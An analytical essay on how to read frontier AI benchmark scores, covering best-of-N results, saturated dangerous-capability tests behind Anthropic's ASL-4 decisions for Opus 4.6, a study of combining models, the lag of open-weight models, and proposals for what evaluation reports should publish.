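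The best result can also depend on how hard the evaluator tries. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up machine-learning code, its best solution was 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup takes an expert about 40 hours, so a test with only the standard scaffold would have placed the model well below that level.

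A maximum is a noisy measure, however. On one long virology task, the best of five attempts fell from 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.79 for Opus 4.6. On a set of questions about creative biology, the same three models' scores rose from 0.488 to 0.524 and 0.603. The virology scores alone would make each new model look less capable than the last, but with only five attempts per model, a lucky or unlucky set could account for part of the decline.

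### What a saturated test can't rule out

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If every model with the capability would pass a test, and a model fails it despite a serious effort to get its best performance, then that model lacks the capability. A pass doesn't settle whether the model has the capability, because it may have only the part that the test measures. Once models pass a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out the capability in those models.

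Opus 4.6 reached this point on many of Anthropic's tests for ASL-4, the next tier of safeguards in the company's safety policy. Anthropic says its automated biology benchmarks for that tier "no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out". It also says this is not evidence of harm, because the tests measure abilities that a dangerous use might require, not the dangerous use itself. To decide that the model had not reached the tier, Anthropic relied mainly on expert testing and on trials in which biologists worked with the model.

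Anthropic also says that Opus 4.6 saturated all its cybersecurity tests, but only one of the two scores it gives as evidence is near the maximum. The model solved about 100% of the tasks in Cybench at least once in 30 attempts. If it solved a task only 15% of the time, it would still have a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, so its single-attempt score may have room to improve. On CyberGym, the model solved 66% of the tasks in one attempt, which leaves plenty of room to measure a better model unless many of the tasks are faulty.

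For autonomous research, the ASL-4 threshold is the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five initially answered that such a replacement was already possible or likely within three months. When Anthropic contacted those five, some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold and the others became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero. The follow-up was reasonable because several of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent, but since Anthropic asked only those five to reconsider, it could only lower the count.

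Benchmark items that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable than it is, which can falsely reassure a developer trying to rule out a capability. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, just under the threshold of half that Anthropic had set for a lower level of autonomy. Anthropic describes the 45 problems as valid. But later that month, OpenAI published the audit that found serious flaws in many of the benchmark's harder problems. If only three of Anthropic's 45 rejected every correct solution, Opus 4.6 solved just over half of the other 42.

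### Why upper bounds are becoming scarce

Fewer benchmarks are now hard enough to show the limits of what frontier models can do. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% upper limit of 60 hours. The upper limit is so high because the model failed too few tasks to pin down its ability more precisely.

Evaluators can write harder tasks, but longer tasks cost more. If they add 50 tasks that take people 32 hours each and time two people on every task, the timings alone require 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Designing the tasks and collecting the timings also takes months, during which models improve, so a benchmark may saturate before it is finished. If progress continues at the pace of early 2026, then by mid-2027 evaluators may no longer be able to use benchmarks from 2026 or earlier to rule out dangerous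 capabilities in frontier models.

The alternatives to benchmarks have their own weaknesses. Controlled trials with human participants measure more directly how much a model helps people in practice, but they can take longer than the time between model releases. Outside experts who answer surveys lack inside information, and a developer's own staff may not be independent. Independent auditors with access to confidential information could avoid both problems, but such audits are still new and depend on public trust in the auditors.

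Unsolved problems offer a partial way out because they have no solutions to leak. Evaluators can compare several models fairly by giving them a new set at the same time, though each problem stops being useful once a solution is public. Frontier models still fail most of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős, but this shows a limit only in their mathematical ability. A model that fails these problems could still be able to attack a computer network, because that doesn't require proving Erdős's conjectures.

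Better upper bounds are also reassuring only while the dangerous capability is absent. If a model acquires it, an accurate test will detect it, and a better benchmark will not restore the reassurance.

### The Capability Frontier study

The best single model's score can also understate what people can do by combining models. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect by running 21 models ten times on every item in 16 benchmarks and calculating the best accuracy attainable at each cost. Most of the team works at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models.

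Estimates of what all the models can achieve together can be biased in two opposite directions. A score from one model and one run is too low, because different models solve different items. But if an evaluator picks the best-performing model for each item after seeing the results, the estimate is too high, because some of those models did best by luck. For example, if all 21 models would solve an item half the time and each made ten attempts, the best observed success rate would average 79%.

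To describe the correct value, let μ be a model's true chance of solving an item. An oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows every μ, would achieve

oracle accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>items</sub> max<sub>models</sub> μ,

where *N* is the number of items. The simple estimate replaces μ with the observed success rate and is therefore too high. Fowler and colleagues found that this bias eventually shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, but that the pattern becomes dependable only at about 50 attempts. With ten, they fitted a more flexible curve and checked the method on simulated data. The correction was largest on the coding test BigCodeBench, where it lowered the oracle's accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. On average, it was only 0.6 points.

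| Method of selection | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors | Cost relative to the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | | 1 |
| Oracle chooses one model per item | 88.8% | 54% | about 0.5 |
| Perfect judge, one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% | about 5.5 |
| Perfect judge, ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% | about 55 |

The paper's abstract presents both the 54% and the 82% as comparisons at matched cost. That description is accurate for the oracle, which was cheaper on average than the best single model, but not for the judge with ten answers from every model, which cost about 55 times as much. Fowler and colleagues believe a more efficient method, such as stopping at the first correct answer, would cost considerably less.

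The percentages also depend on how one averages. On the Python version of HumanEval-X, the oracle raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.5%, an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench, it raised accuracy by 8.2 points, but this reduced errors by only 14%. Averaging these percentages gives a large influence to benchmarks where accuracy is already near 100%, and five of the 16 benchmarks are versions of HumanEval-X in different programming languages. If one averages accuracy first, the error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2% with the oracle (a 36% reduction) and to 4.8% with the judge and ten answers (a 73% reduction).

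Fowler and colleagues write that the frontier is "not a deployment strategy". Nobody can deploy the oracle, because it requires knowing how often each model would solve a question before the question is asked. A real selection program has to predict this from the wording. The perfect judge always recognises a correct answer and costs nothing, so on a multiple-choice test it is the answer key. With one answer from each of the 21 models, it scored 100% on GPQA Diamond, but it would have scored 99.8% if every model had guessed at random among the four options.

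The judge is more realistic where success is easy to check, as it often is for an attacker. The 82% figure may therefore give a rough idea of what a wealthy attacker could gain by combining models.

### Which part of the distribution answers which question

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes a strong default model, which performs well across many datasets, from a model that reaches a peak no other model matches. A poor default can still be valuable for its peaks, and a good default may not improve on any of the best results already available. Questions about AI can likewise concern either broad performance or peak performance.

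| Question | Relevant part of the distribution | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone misuse it? | Best model, best scaffold, best of many attempts | Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench tasks within 30 attempts |
| Can a business rely on it? | Weakest results across items and repeated attempts | Opus 4.6 scored zero on 41% of OpenRCA cases |
| How far has an ability spread? | Median model and best open-weight model | Open-weight models trail by about 4 months in general and 6 to 7 in cybersecurity |

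Businesses need to know whether a model fails unpredictably or always on the same tasks, and an average score doesn't show this. Opus 4.6 solved 91.9% of the retail customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. If its failures were independent, it would get through ten tasks in a row without a failure only 43% of the time. If it always failed the same 8% of requests, a business could send those to a person and rely on the model for the rest. With 15 runs of every Terminal-Bench task, Anthropic could have reported the share of tasks that the model solved in at least 12 runs (80%).

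For a business, an 80% time horizon is a better guide than the 50% horizon in METR's headlines. With a slope of 0.6 in METR's formula, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours becomes about 2.4 hours at 80% reliability. Extending the curve to 99% gives less than four minutes, though that is a long extrapolation.

Some published measures of reliability show how predictable a model is, not whether it succeeds. Fowler and colleagues give a model the highest reliability on an item if it always succeeds or always fails, and the lowest if it succeeds half the time. A model that always failed every item would therefore score 100%. GPT-5-mini came first with 90.2% and GLM-4.6 last with 76.3%.

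The median model shows how far an ability has spread among developers. In Epoch's data from the second quarter of 2026, the median model was about level with GPT-5, which led in August 2025, so it was roughly nine months behind the frontier.

The best open-weight model shows what people outside the large companies can access better than the median does. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The figures can differ because the gap in months is the time since closed models reached the open model's level, while the gap in points is the distance to the best closed model now. If a closed model beats the previous record by a wide margin, the gap in points grows immediately, but the gap in months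 grows only as time passes.

The lag also varies by skill. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten it measured for earlier open models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

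In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and in September it had found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Because the tests differ, these figures don't show that the gap has widened since AISI's measurement. But they suggest that after a cyber capability first appears in a closed model, defenders have only about half a year before anyone can download a model that has it. A developer can monitor a closed model's users or withdraw the model, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

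### What a flat or falling top score supports

Benchmark scores have an upper limit, and their spread narrows near it. A bounded-distribution argument is a way of interpreting a change in the top score based on these two facts. Such arguments are useful for rejecting hasty conclusions but provide little evidence of progress.

Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and both scores were close to the effective ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, so the flat result can't show whether coding ability improved. Evidence of improvement has to come from tests with more room for scores to rise, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Opus 4.6 gained 5.6 points.

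| Result on a fixed test | Reasonable inference | Unsupported inference |
|---|---|---|
| The top score is flat near the effective ceiling | The test no longer separates the best models | Progress has stopped, or has continued unseen |
| The top score is flat far below the effective ceiling | Progress on this kind of task has probably slowed | Progress has slowed in general |
| The top score falls while the average rises | The typical model improved, and no newer model matched the old record | The best models are worse in general, or the fall is itself a sign of progress |
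| Scores bunch together near the ceiling | Differences in percentage points have become small | The models are equally capable |
| Every model scores zero | The models rarely or never solve such items in this set-up | A better scaffold or more attempts would also fail |

All these inferences require the same set-up for every model and enough items to rule out chance. In a trial at Anthropic, experts wrote laboratory protocols with a model's help, and the average protocol score fell from 0.61 with Opus 4.5 to 0.52 with Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 group had only three days for the task, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. The shorter time could explain the fall, so the result is weak evidence that the newer model gave less help.

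Gould's explanation, that the best results fell because the competition improved, doesn't apply to a fixed test. A narrower spread can explain why no newer model reached the old record, but the newer leader is still worse than the older one on that test.

### What a report should publish

A few additions to reports on frontier models would prevent most of these misreadings.

- The number of attempts and successes for every item. From these counts, readers can calculate the average, the chance of at least one success, the share of items solved reliably, and the error in a comparison of two models. Developers can number the items if the questions must stay secret.
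- Every setting, snapshot and private variant tested, with its score. Readers need this to judge how much of the best result comes from selection.
- Scores with a common scaffold beside scores with each model's best scaffold. The common scaffold isolates the difference between models, and the best one shows what a determined user can achieve.
- The previous model's results on the same version of each test, including saturated tests. Anthropic left out biology tests that had already saturated with Opus 4.5, so readers can't check whether Opus 4.6 did worse on any of them.
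- The expected score from guessing and an estimate of the share of faulty items. These determine how much room for improvement remains and whether a low score reflects the model or the test.
- For any claim that a capability is absent, the test that the model failed and the reason a capable model would have passed it. If no such test exists, the developer should state whose judgment the claim rests on and how they reached it.
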